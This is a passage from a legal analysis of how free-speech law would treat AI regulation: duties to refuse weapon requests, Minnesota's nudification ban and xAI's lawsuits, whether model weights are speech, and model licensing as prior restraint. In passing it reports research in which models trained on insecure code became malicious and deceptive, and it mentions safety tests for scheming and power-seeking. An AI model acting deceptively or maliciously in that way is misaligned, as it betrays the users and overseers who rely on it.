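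The *ECHR Analytics Dashboard* uses a better measure, the share of cases invoking an article in which the court found a violation of it. Even that rate would not be comparable to Valeska's 40 percent. The Strasbourg court rejects most applications as inadmissible before considering the merits, and applicants must normally try their national courts first, whereas American appeals courts must decide most appeals that losing parties bring. The disputes also differ, since many of the Turkish cases involve criminal prosecutions of journalists and politicians, while Valeska's largest group includes rules on parades, signs and noise. A court could have a high success rate because it protects speech strongly or because the governments before it behave badly.

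Cases about similar laws make a better comparison. The Supreme Court of Canada in 1995 and the US Supreme Court in 2001 both had to decide how far a government could restrict tobacco advertising. In *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly*, the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor advertising of cigars and smokeless tobacco within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The ban would have covered most of the state's largest cities, and the Court faulted Massachusetts for failing to consider carefully how much speech to adults it would prevent. The courts had different names for their tests, *Central Hudson* in the US and proportionality in Canada, but both objected that the government had restricted more advertising than it could justify.

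### Valeska's four-part test

Valeska wants courts to replace the various forms of intermediate scrutiny with one test of interest, proof, burden and alternatives. In his example, a city bans amplified sound in a park after 10 p.m. The city would first have to identify a specific harm, such as noise that disturbs the neighbours. It would then need evidence that the ban reduces that harm, and exemptions that let the same noise continue would weaken its case. Next, the court would work out which speakers lose an audience and whether they have a realistic way to reach it. Finally, the city would have to explain why a decibel limit or action against repeat offenders would not work about as well, though it would not have to rule out every imaginable alternative.

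To defend the example statute's release limit, the government would have to say which harm it expects from released weights and show that models that fail the safety test make that harm more likely. The court would consider what outside researchers lose. The government would then have to explain why it couldn't let developers share the weights only with approved researchers.

Valeska calls this proportionality review, but none of the four steps is a separate comparison of a law's benefit with its harm to speech. Suppose a release ban slightly reduces a danger but ends a valuable field of research, and no milder rule would reduce the danger as much. A German court could still strike down the ban at the balancing stage, but an American court using Valeska's test would have no obvious step at which to do so. The test also applies only to laws that qualify for intermediate scrutiny, so it would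 not help a state defend a refusal duty that a judge had classed as content-based.

Other scholars would reform the doctrine differently. John Inazu, an American law professor, would apply a revised form of strict scrutiny, with a proportionality step, throughout First Amendment law. Valeska replies that judges would either strike down too many ordinary rules or weaken strict scrutiny to save them. Bhagwat proposed splitting intermediate scrutiny into separate tests again, because he thought merging them had made it harder for the Supreme Court to control the quality of lower courts' decisions. Valeska thinks the proposal made sense in 2007 but would now undo courts' progress towards a common method.

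He also warns that this progress could be reversed. In his view, the Court in *Paxton* and *TikTok v. Garland* went through the steps of intermediate scrutiny without enforcing them, and no justice in either case wrote separately to ask for a more rigorous version. Even Kagan accepted in her dissent that intermediate scrutiny is lenient, which was one of her reasons for wanting strict scrutiny. Lower courts may now apply the weaker version in ordinary cases. Valeska expects judges to be most tempted to relax the test when a government invokes national security, public order or the protection of children. Governments often defend AI laws on those grounds, so a court could recite all four parts of his test and still uphold a release ban on thin evidence.

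## Output controls and duties to refuse dangerous requests

An American government defending the example statute's refusal duty would first argue that instructions for mass-casualty weapons fall into an unprotected category of speech, because otherwise the duty would probably face strict scrutiny. Most of the categories that might fit depend on what the speaker wanted or knew. A developer whose model answers millions of strangers doesn't want them to kill anyone, and seldom knows that a particular user plans to.

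### Incitement and help with a crime

The Supreme Court strictly applied *Brandenburg*'s imminence requirement for incitement in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). It reversed the conviction of an anti-war demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later, because he had proposed, at most, illegal action at some indefinite time. Weapon instructions are usually even further from incitement because they explain how to do something without urging anyone to do it, and a reader may act on them years later or never. A chatbot that pressed an angry user to attack someone that evening would come closer, although a court would still have to decide whose purpose counted.

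Speech integral to crime is a better fit, since it has no imminence requirement. The category goes back to *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which union members picketed an ice company to make it agree not to sell to non-union pedlars. That agreement would have broken Missouri's competition law, and the Court upheld an order against the picketing. The category also covers soliciting a crime and helping someone commit one, but again the speaker's purpose matters. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration after reading it to cover only people who purposely solicit or assist specific unlawful acts.

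The closest precedent involving an instruction manual is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin Press had published *Hit Man*, a book presented as a guide for contract killers. In 1993 Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill his ex-wife, and Perry murdered her, the couple's disabled son and the boy's nurse, following many of the book's instructions. The victims' relatives sued the publisher. To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded that it had intended to assist criminals and knew that some buyers would use the book to plan murders. The trial judge ruled for Paladin under *Brandenburg*, but a federal appeals court reversed, holding that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher who intentionally helps a murderer. Paladin settled in 1999 and withdrew the book.

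*Rice* is hard to extend because Paladin conceded intent. The appeals court thought a jury could also have inferred intent from the book and its marketing, but it warned that liability for merely foreseeable misuse might threaten innocent publishers. A developer that trains its model to refuse weapon requests has evidence of the opposite intent, even if the training sometimes fails.

Congress wrote a similar limit into section 842(p), its 1999 law on instructions for explosives and weapons of mass destruction. Prosecutors must prove either that the defendant spread instructions intending them to further a federal crime of violence, or that the defendant taught a particular person while knowing that this person intended such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Jarrett Smith, an American soldier, pleaded guilty under the section in 2020 after giving bomb-making information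 to people online, one of whom was an undercover agent.

An ordinary chatbot answer meets neither condition. The developer doesn't share the user's purpose, and any plan the user announces reaches a computer system rather than an employee. American courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees and agents know, and they haven't settled whether a model's processing of a prompt could also count as knowledge. A company whose staff read a flagged conversation and left the account open would be easier to prosecute. The existing crimes therefore apply to people who misuse a model and to developers who knowingly help them, but not to a developer who has simply built a model that will answer anyone.

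### Volokh's exception for extreme harms

Eugene Volokh, whose work with Lemley and Henderson defends listener rights in AI output, addressed this gap in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). He uses the term for communication that makes it easier for some recipients to commit a crime or escape punishment, whether or not the speaker intends that result. Both a chemistry textbook and a news report on how burglars defeated an alarm can qualify.

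Volokh doubts that intent is a good way to separate protected instructions from unprotected ones. Two publishers may print the same text, one out of malice and the other out of scholarly interest, and a criminal gets the same help from both. Jurors who have to guess at motives may also rely on the publisher's politics. He would protect crime-facilitating speech in general, but allow governments to restrict it in three situations:

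- the speaker tells a few people whom the speaker knows to be likely to use it for crime
- the information has virtually no lawful use
- the information could help cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack, even if it also has lawful uses

The exception for extraordinary harm closely fits the refusal duty and requires no bad intent. A federal judge had reasoned similarly in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when he stopped a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. But Volokh was proposing an exception, and in *Stevens* the Court later required a long tradition of regulation before recognising a new category of unprotected speech. A government would do better to use his reasoning to argue that the refusal duty survives strict scrutiny.

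Strict scrutiny would probably apply, because the duty singles out a subject, unlike the billboard rule in *City of Austin*. After *Chiles*, the government can't avoid that scrutiny by calling the duty product design. The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, one of the few cases in which the Supreme Court has upheld a speech restriction under strict scrutiny. The federal law at issue banned training for designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. Prosecutors had to prove that a trainer knew of the group's terrorist status or activities, but not that the trainer wanted to promote violence. The case therefore helps a government that can't prove bad intent, but it is less useful for defending the refusal duty's breadth, because the federal law covered only designated groups and the duty would affect chatbot users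 who aren't on any such list.

The duty to refuse would have a reasonable chance of being upheld if it covered only detailed help with weapons capable of killing large numbers of people, did not restrict general scientific information, and gave vetted researchers another way to get answers. The outcome would still depend heavily on how likely the court required the harm to be. The clause as written is weaker because it has no research exception, which a challenger could propose as a less restrictive alternative.

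### The refusal duty in Europe

EU law already regulates weapon instructions as online content. Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since June 2022, lets a national authority order a hosting service to remove terrorist content within an hour. Such content includes instructions on making or using explosives, firearms, other weapons or hazardous substances for the purpose of committing a terrorist offence. A host that persistently ignores removal orders can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

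The regulation does not require chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. It covers services that store material for users and make it available to the public, so a chatbot's private answer to one person probably falls outside it. If the user posts the answer on a forum, an authority can order the forum to remove it.

The authority doesn't have to show that the forum wanted to help a terrorist. EU law requires such proof only for criminal punishment. Under a 2017 directive on terrorism, teaching someone to make weapons is a crime if the teacher acts intentionally and knows that the pupil means to use the skills for terrorism. US law sets a similar condition in section 842(p), but the EU also has a preventive measure that requires no guilty mind.

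The regulation exempts material published for education, journalism, art or research, and the authority must examine the material's true purpose. A model can't easily do the same because it usually has only the user's own account of their purpose, and someone planning a poisoning can claim to be a toxicologist. A refusal duty with a similar exemption would need some way to check users, such as separate access for laboratories whose identity and work the developer has verified.

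A proportionality court could find the duty to refuse suitable even if refusals didn't prevent every attack, though it would want evidence that models give more help than a library does. Verified access would matter most at the next step, necessity, where the court would consider milder alternatives. Punishing users after an attack would be milder but much less effective. Letting models answer questions from verified laboratories would reduce safety only slightly, so a state that didn't allow this would struggle to defend its law.

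At the balancing stage, the court would consider how refusals affect people with lawful reasons to ask. A vaccine researcher or a weapons inspector might lose time, or turn to a model with weaker safeguards. These harms are small if the filter blocks only detailed weapon instructions, but they grow if it also blocks legitimate requests. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), which concerned platforms' duty to prevent copyright infringement. It said that a filter unable to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression, but it upheld the duty because the law contained safeguards for users. On that reasoning, a refusal duty should survive if it defines precisely what must be refused, gives verified users access and lets people contest mistakes, but its survival would be doubtful without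 those safeguards.

The closest EU rule for developers is Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires those who make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It is less restrictive than the example statute's duty because it lets developers decide how much to rely on refusals.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota has gone further than the example statute's output control, which covers only sexual images made without the person's consent. House File 1606, which its governor signed on 7 May 2026, forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image of an identifiable person. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026) explains in *Minnesota's Nudification Ban Could Punish People Over Parodies and Stripped-Down Selfies* that this means altering or generating a realistic image to show an intimate part that the original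 did not. Intimate parts include the inner thigh. The penalty can reach $500,000 for each access, download or use, and the people depicted can also sue.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the evidence for Minnesota's nudification ban. Three women told legislators that a man they trusted had made pornographic images of them. One said he had used a photo from her private Facebook account and had targeted more than 80 other women. Legislators also heard an estimate that users of one AI tool had produced three million realistic sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) attributes the three million images to Grok, xAI's AI model. Of the 198 legislators who voted, only one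 opposed the ban.

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, calling it an overbroad, content-based restriction on speech. The early rulings were about timing. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused a temporary order on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months to ask for one. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction, finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He then declined to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*.

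The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, suspended the ban on 2 October. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Courts usually consider a challenger's chance of winning before granting such an order, so it is a modest sign in xAI's favour. The appeal was still pending in early November, and no court had ruled on the First Amendment question.

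Minnesota mainly argues that the law regulates a tool, so xAI isn't speaking when it provides the software. xAI itself calls Grok Imagine, its image generator, a tool and a product, and describes the output as images "that users create". The state adds that xAI can't rely on its users' rights to bring the case either, because it prohibits them from nudifying people and has sued some who did. xAI cites the same prohibition and lawsuits as evidence of responsible conduct.

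The tool argument may not let the state avoid strict scrutiny, because a company can tell whether its tool has broken the law only by looking at what an image shows. The ban doesn't apply to a tool that changes a person's hair, for example. Minnesota replies that nudity is not inherently expressive, and compares the ban to strip-club rules aimed at nearby crime. But the state's stated concern is the injury to the person depicted, which comes from what the image shows.

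The state has a stronger argument about the form of the lawsuit. xAI has brought a facial challenge, asking the court to block the whole law before anyone has enforced it. Under *Moody*, the company must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Minnesota says that most nudified images are plainly abusive and that xAI has offered no figures on lawful ones. xAI could therefore lose even if some applications of the law are unconstitutional.

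Minnesota also claims that AI-generated pornographic images of children have no protection under *Ferber*, but this is less certain in the Eighth Circuit than Minnesota suggests. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), a man had created an image by placing a girl's face on an adult's body. The court declined to treat the image as unprotected because no child had been abused to make it, but upheld his conviction under strict scrutiny because of the harm to the girl. The same reasoning would support a narrow ban on nudified images of children, and probably one on such images of adults made without consent.

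### Consent and missing exceptions

House File 1606 applies whether or not the person depicted consented. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who thinks Grok would break the law if she uploaded a photo of herself in a sundress and asked to see herself in a bikini. Elizabeth Nolan Brown cites a *South Park* parody that showed a fake Donald Trump wandering naked in a desert.

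Minnesota answers that a woman who wants a nude photo of herself can take one. The law still lets people edit images with software such as Photoshop if they apply substantial skill of their own. The state also argues that parody is exempt because the ban covers only images realistic enough to deceive a reasonable person. That exemption may be too narrow, since the caption or setting of a realistic image can make the joke obvious.

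xAI compares the law with Minnesota's earlier ban on sharing intimate images without consent, which the state's supreme court upheld under strict scrutiny in *State v. Casillas* (2020). In a filing that Techdirt quotes, the company says the new law lacks the features that saved the old one, including a consent rule, a requirement of a guilty state of mind and exceptions for material of public value. This is xAI's most persuasive argument on tailoring, because the state's own earlier law is a ready example of a less restrictive measure.

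Minnesota replies that the older laws, which ban sharing images or require their removal, help only after someone has made an image and the victim has found it. The state says more than half of victims don't know who made theirs. In its view, the injury occurs when the tool produces the image. This argument supports a rule that applies to providers, but doesn't explain why the rule should cover images that people request of themselves.

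### Strict liability and the state of mind a speech law requires

A provider can be liable under the Minnesota law even if it forbids nudification and a user gets past its technical blocks. This is strict liability, meaning the state doesn't have to prove that the provider meant to do wrong or was careless. In speech cases, American courts normally require some proof of fault, even when the speech has little or no value, so that fear of making a mistake doesn't deter people from lawful speech.

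| Speech | State of mind required | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement | An aim of producing imminent crime | *Brandenburg* (1969) |
| True threats | Recklessness, meaning conscious disregard of a substantial risk that others will take the words as a threat of violence | *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) |
| Defamation of a public official | Knowledge that the statement is false, or reckless disregard of whether it is | *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) |
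| Defamation of a private person | Some fault, usually negligence | *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) |
| Sale of obscene books | Some knowledge of the contents | *Smith v. California* (1959) |

*Sullivan* and *Gertz* were civil cases, so Minnesota can't dismiss the state-of-mind requirement on the ground that its penalties are civil. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, the law professor Kosseff (2026) thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind AI companies must have before a state can hold them liable.

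The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that xAI cannot claim ignorance. xAI says it suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and made more than 70,000 reports to the national centre for missing and exploited children. It can also disable the feature selectively. These facts would help the state prove recklessness, but the statute doesn't require it to. They also help xAI, because a careful provider would suspend accounts and report abuse.

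Requiring that the provider know about each image would make the law too weak. No employee sees most images before the user does, so the provider would almost never be liable. Lawmakers could instead apply the fault requirement to the system as a whole. A provider would be liable if it knew that its tool regularly produced such images and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. This rule would resemble the recklessness standard in *Counterman* and would give companies a reason to improve their filters, whereas the Minnesota law imposes the same penalty for a single failure on a company with excellent filters as on one with none.

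The European Court of Human Rights has also objected to liability without fault, though it treats fault as one factor among several. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), it let Estonia hold a news site liable for readers' hateful comments, partly because the comments were clearly unlawful, the site had left them up for weeks and the award was only €320. In *MTE and Index.hu v. Hungary* (2016), it found a violation because Hungarian courts had held two websites liable for milder comments without weighing the websites' rights. The judges said such liability required "excessive and impracticable forethought". A nudified image of a real person is closer to the comments in *Delfi*, but a $500,000 penalty for one successful evasion would be hard to justify.

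### The EU's ban

The EU has added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. For adults, it covers images made without consent, so Tewson's picture of herself in a bikini would not break it. During the negotiations, the European Parliament also wanted to exempt systems with effective safety measures against such images. That exemption would have shifted the focus from whether one user got past the safeguards to what the provider did to prevent misuse.

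State of mind also affects the penalty. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a company that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities must consider, among other things, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice read a similar provision of EU data protection law to require at least negligence before any fine. If it reads the AI Act the same way, the EU too will require fault before a fine, although a company that was not at fault could still have to change its product.

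A proportionality court would give the victim's interest more weight than an American court might. Article 8 of the European Convention protects private life, and in *Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021) the Strasbourg court held that Russia had violated it by failing to protect a woman from abuse by her former partner, which included publishing intimate photos of her. If a company challenged the EU ban, judges would therefore have to weigh its freedom of expression against another person's right. The ban should survive if authorities apply it to images made without consent and take account of reasonable precautions. Minnesota's version would probably fail at the necessity step, because adding a consent rule would spare lawful images and protect victims just as well.

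The example statute's output control already has a consent rule. The control would probably be upheld against users under both methods, although *Casillas* concerned sharing, and American courts have less experience with images that someone makes but never shows anyone. The word "offer" leaves it unclear whether the clause applies to providers of every image generator that someone could misuse. An American court might limit it to providers who intend their models to be used that way. To cover careless providers as well, a legislature would have to specify what they must know and which precautions are enough.

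### xAI's claim that Colorado is steering Grok

While a ban on sexual images makes a developer withhold content, in a second lawsuit xAI accuses Colorado of making Grok express the state's opinions. The suit, filed on 9 April 2026, challenges a 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how AI systems treat or affect people by race, sex and other protected characteristics. The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) explains that the law required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination and to disclose how they did so. The law exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

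xAI said that compliance would require it to retrain or constrain Grok. In the words of the complaint that Jacobs quotes in *xAI sues Colorado over AI law*, the law would make the model "promote the state's ideological views on various matters, racial justice in particular". xAI also relied on its users' right to receive information and on the *Moody* decision, according to Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, but argued that the law violated equal protection.

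If a state required chatbots to take the state's side on racial justice, an American court would almost certainly strike the rule down as viewpoint discrimination. It is less clear that Colorado's law did this. The law defined high-risk systems by their role in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. An employer that uses AI to reject applicants is making a hiring decision, which anti-discrimination law has long regulated. A rule about that decision need not control what Grok tells a user about affirmative action. xAI's claim is strongest if developers could comply only by changing the general-purpose model, which would also affect ordinary conversations.

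A court applying proportionality review would accept preventing discrimination as a legitimate aim, but it would also ask whether a less restrictive measure could achieve that aim. If an employer could test and correct its own hiring system, a duty to retrain the underlying model would be hard to justify as necessary. The diversity exemption would need its own justification, but it would not decide the case.

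Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, before it took effect, and the new law starts on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that the lawsuit was continuing, enforcement was suspended, and the state attorney general was preparing rules under the new law. The repeal may remove the provisions that xAI challenged. To continue its free speech claim, xAI would have to show that the new law also forces it to change what Grok says.

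## Licensing models and restricting the release of weights

The example statute's third clause requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before deploying a frontier model. The fifth forbids a developer from releasing the weights of a model that fails a prescribed safety test. Both clauses apply before a model reaches the public, and American courts are most distrustful of speech laws that apply at that stage. But this matters only if a model is expression, or if releasing one is a way of expressing something. The closest precedents on that question concern computer code.

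### Code as speech

Lawyers who argue that "code is speech" usually cite three federal appeals court rulings from around 2000. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause re-examined all three and found them more complicated than that argument suggests.

*Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999) concerned export rules that required a licence before anyone could publish encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish a program he had written. The court distinguished source code, the text that programmers write and read, from object code, the version a machine runs. It held that source code was expressive as cryptographers used it, because they used it to state hypotheses exactly and to check one another's work. A dissenting judge called source code "a building tool". The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the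 case but never did so, and the ruling is therefore not binding precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The court went further, treating all source code as protected, whether or not anyone had used it to express an idea. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The judges left the question of what code does for the next stage of the analysis, where they called for intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed.

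In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a website had violated federal copyright law by posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court said that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, and that what a program communicates to an ordinary user may or may not be. But it treated code that one programmer shares with another as speech, in source or object form. It still upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny, because the law applied to the program for its capacity to unlock discs.

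### The printed gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to anyone in the state who wasn't a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

The appeals court for New Jersey rejected that argument in February 2026. Krause wrote that the First Amendment does not cover code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. She borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank may be the best way to teach someone how to rob one, but nobody has a free speech right to do it. She also rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to music, because a score has no purely functional use, whereas a program can make something happen without expressing anything.

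Under Krause's test, a judge considers the kind of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and what, if anything, the code conveys. Defense Distributed had not explained which of its files could drive a printer or what ideas they contained. The trial judge had invited the company to add those facts, and it had declined. The appeals court therefore upheld his dismissal of the case without deciding whether the gun files are speech.

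Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) presents the ruling as good news for technology companies because it confirms that code can be protected if judges find it expressive enough. The company's lawyers see it as a retreat. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) ask the US Supreme Court to settle when a court should consider what code does. Under *Junger*, a court considers this after deciding that the code is covered as speech, when it weighs the government's justification. Krause considers it first, so the government doesn't have to justify the restriction unless the challenger shows that the code is expressive.

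According to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey waived its right to respond. The Court then asked for a response, which usually means at least one justice wants a closer look. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and the Court had not yet decided whether to take the case.

### Whether weights are expression

People can run model weights but can't read them, and courts in the code cases haven't settled what that means for First Amendment protection. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue that a file of weights fails both parts of the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires a particular message and an audience that would probably understand it. They point out that leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing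 power just to begin interpreting one medium-sized model.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion by separating an AI system's training algorithms from its weights. Engineers write the algorithms in languages such as Python, teach them in graduate courses and argue about them, so the algorithms are probably protected. The weights have a weaker claim to protection because they are numbers that instruct a machine. Paradis divides the system in the same place but applies strict scrutiny to restrictions on weights and only intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on most algorithms, because he considers what the weights were made from rather than who can read them.

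Mark and Scher support their view by comparing weights to object code, which they say the *Bernstein* court refused to protect. But as Krause points out, the *Bernstein* judges expressed no opinion on object code, because they had no evidence of anyone using it expressively. *Corley* protected object code that programmers share with each other. The First Amendment may therefore protect a file even if people can't easily read it.

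Paradis's best evidence that weights can carry a point of view comes from China, where officials audit models' training data as well as their answers, and developers remove politically awkward material before training begins. A government could control what people learn from a model in this way without censoring its answers. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government should fail, but they reach that conclusion by asking what the law is for, so they don't have to treat every file of weights as speech. This approach works well when the government's purpose is obvious, but less well when officials write a political requirement into what they call a safety test.

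A developer might have a stronger case if it relied on research. Scientists who study how models work publish findings about particular weights, modify those weights and share the results so that others can check them. The cryptographers in *Bernstein* used source code in much the same way. A laboratory that released weights with a paper explaining them could give a judge the specific evidence of expressive use that Defense Distributed left out.

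Many people who download a model only want to run it. Under Krause's test, coverage depends on the use that a law burdens, so the First Amendment might cover a model file when one laboratory sends it to another but not when a shop uses it to answer customers. Public release serves both groups, and no court has said which use should determine coverage. A release limit with an exception for transfers between researchers would not burden the use with the best claim to protection.

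### What the safety test measures

If the First Amendment covers weights, the government will want courts to apply intermediate scrutiny, as the court did in *Corley*, where the law was aimed at the DVD program's function. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein make this argument about California's SB 1047, which was still before the legislature when they wrote. The bill would have restricted weights because of what they enable people to do. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which also stops protesters from burning effigies.

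The comparison is less exact for language models than for DVDs. Running the DVD program unlocks a disc, but running a language model produces text, and a safety test may consist of reading that text. If the model fails because it explained how to grow a pathogen, a judge could find that the law depends on content and apply strict scrutiny. A test of whether the model can break into a computer network is easier to describe as a test of function. The release limit in the example statute refers only to "a prescribed safety test", so whether it is constitutional may depend on which test the regulator prescribes.

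Mark and Scher accept that a court might well treat text-based tests as content-based. They also discuss how training a model to pass a weapons test could change its answers to other questions. Researchers found that models trained to write insecure code sometimes became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. If a weapons test had a similar effect, a developer could argue that the law had altered lawful speech.

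If strict scrutiny applied, Mark and Scher would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. The Supreme Court reasoned that even training a terrorist group in peaceful activities frees up its resources for violence, and they think a dangerous open model would similarly save such groups money and effort. But the law in *Holder* left people free to speak independently and covered only help given in coordination with designated groups, whereas a developer that posts weights for everyone isn't coordinating with anyone.

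### How prior restraint law developed

The modern American rule begins with *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state law let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Jay Near's *Saturday Press* had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters, in articles full of antisemitic abuse, and a judge barred him from publishing it. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Officials could sue Near for libel after he published, but they couldn't silence him in advance. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed a few exceptions, such as for reports of troopship sailing dates in wartime.

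The Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), tested the exception for national security. The government asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, six to three, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher treat those words as the legal test. Only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, so a future court could choose a different test, though probably not a lenient one.

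*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the rare case in which the government won such an order. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Morland had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he barred publication because he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner.

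About six months later a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case and the magazine printed the article. No higher court reviewed Warren's order, so the best American precedent for suppressing dangerous technical information is one trial judge's decision. Restrictions on weights could fail in the same way, because a court order can't retrieve a file that people have already copied.

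Film censorship produced a different line of cases. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Ronald Freedman showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, who would have approved it. The Supreme Court allowed Maryland to require submission, but only with procedural safeguards:

1. The censor must either license the film or go to court within a short, fixed time.
2. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected.
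3. The court must decide promptly.

Under other cases, a licensing law must also set clear standards for approval. Mark and Scher say that a content-neutral licence doesn't need such procedural safeguards, citing *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for events in parks. In *Thomas*, the Court excused the city from the *Freedman* rules but still required adequate standards and effective review by a court.

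Whether the release limit is a prior restraint depends on who runs the safety test. If the developer runs it and the state prosecutes the developer afterwards for releasing a model that failed, the clause resembles an ordinary criminal law. If the developer must wait for an official to run the test, the clause works as a licence. Mark and Scher assume this kind of approval system.

### Classifying AI research

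Mark and Scher also consider a proposal, not included in the example statute, to classify dangerous AI research even when private scientists produce it. They give the example of physicists led by Leo Szilard, who in 1940 withheld results that could have helped Germany build a bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it.

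Szilard and his colleagues chose to keep quiet, so their example doesn't show whether a government may compel silence. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing a classification scheme against publication would usually be a "classic" prior restraint, the kind at issue in *Near* and the Pentagon Papers case. They consider a model licence an "administrative" prior restraint, to which the *Freedman* safeguards apply. Oddly, this could make it easier for the government to ban the release of a dangerous model than to ban a paper explaining how to build one, because the paper is plainly speech.

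### A press licence or a drug approval

Mark and Scher want model licensing to resemble the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. An aircraft maker needs one certificate for its design and another for production. A drug company reports to the regulator at each stage of testing. The builder of a nuclear plant must include features that prevent accidents. The regulators in these systems don't consider what the product says. Mark and Scher think a model licence would be similar, because safety tests check for dangerous conduct such as scheming and power-seeking. Their example of real censorship is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that responds with a request to "talk about something else" when users raise the Tiananmen Square protests.

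Their contrast is fair with respect to the government's purpose. But they also describe blocking bioweapon instructions as closer to banning conduct than banning speech, and they wrote before *Chiles* rejected that kind of relabelling of speech as conduct. On the project's summary page, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) calls the analysis "a starting point for future work" in an area outside the supervising team's expertise.

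*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) offers a better way to choose between the two comparisons. An Ohio city let its mayor decide, for almost any reason, who could put newspaper boxes on public pavements. The Supreme Court allowed a newspaper to challenge the whole scheme before applying for a permit, because a mayor with that power could punish papers that criticised him. The Court distinguished this scheme from building permits, which are poorly suited to censorship.

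The licence in the example statute is closer to the newspaper-box permits. Millions of people ask chatbots about politics and medicine, and the clause sets no grounds for refusing approval. A developer waiting for permission to launch would have good reason to make its model give the answers the regulator wanted. The export rules in *Bernstein* failed for similar reasons. The court found that they gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

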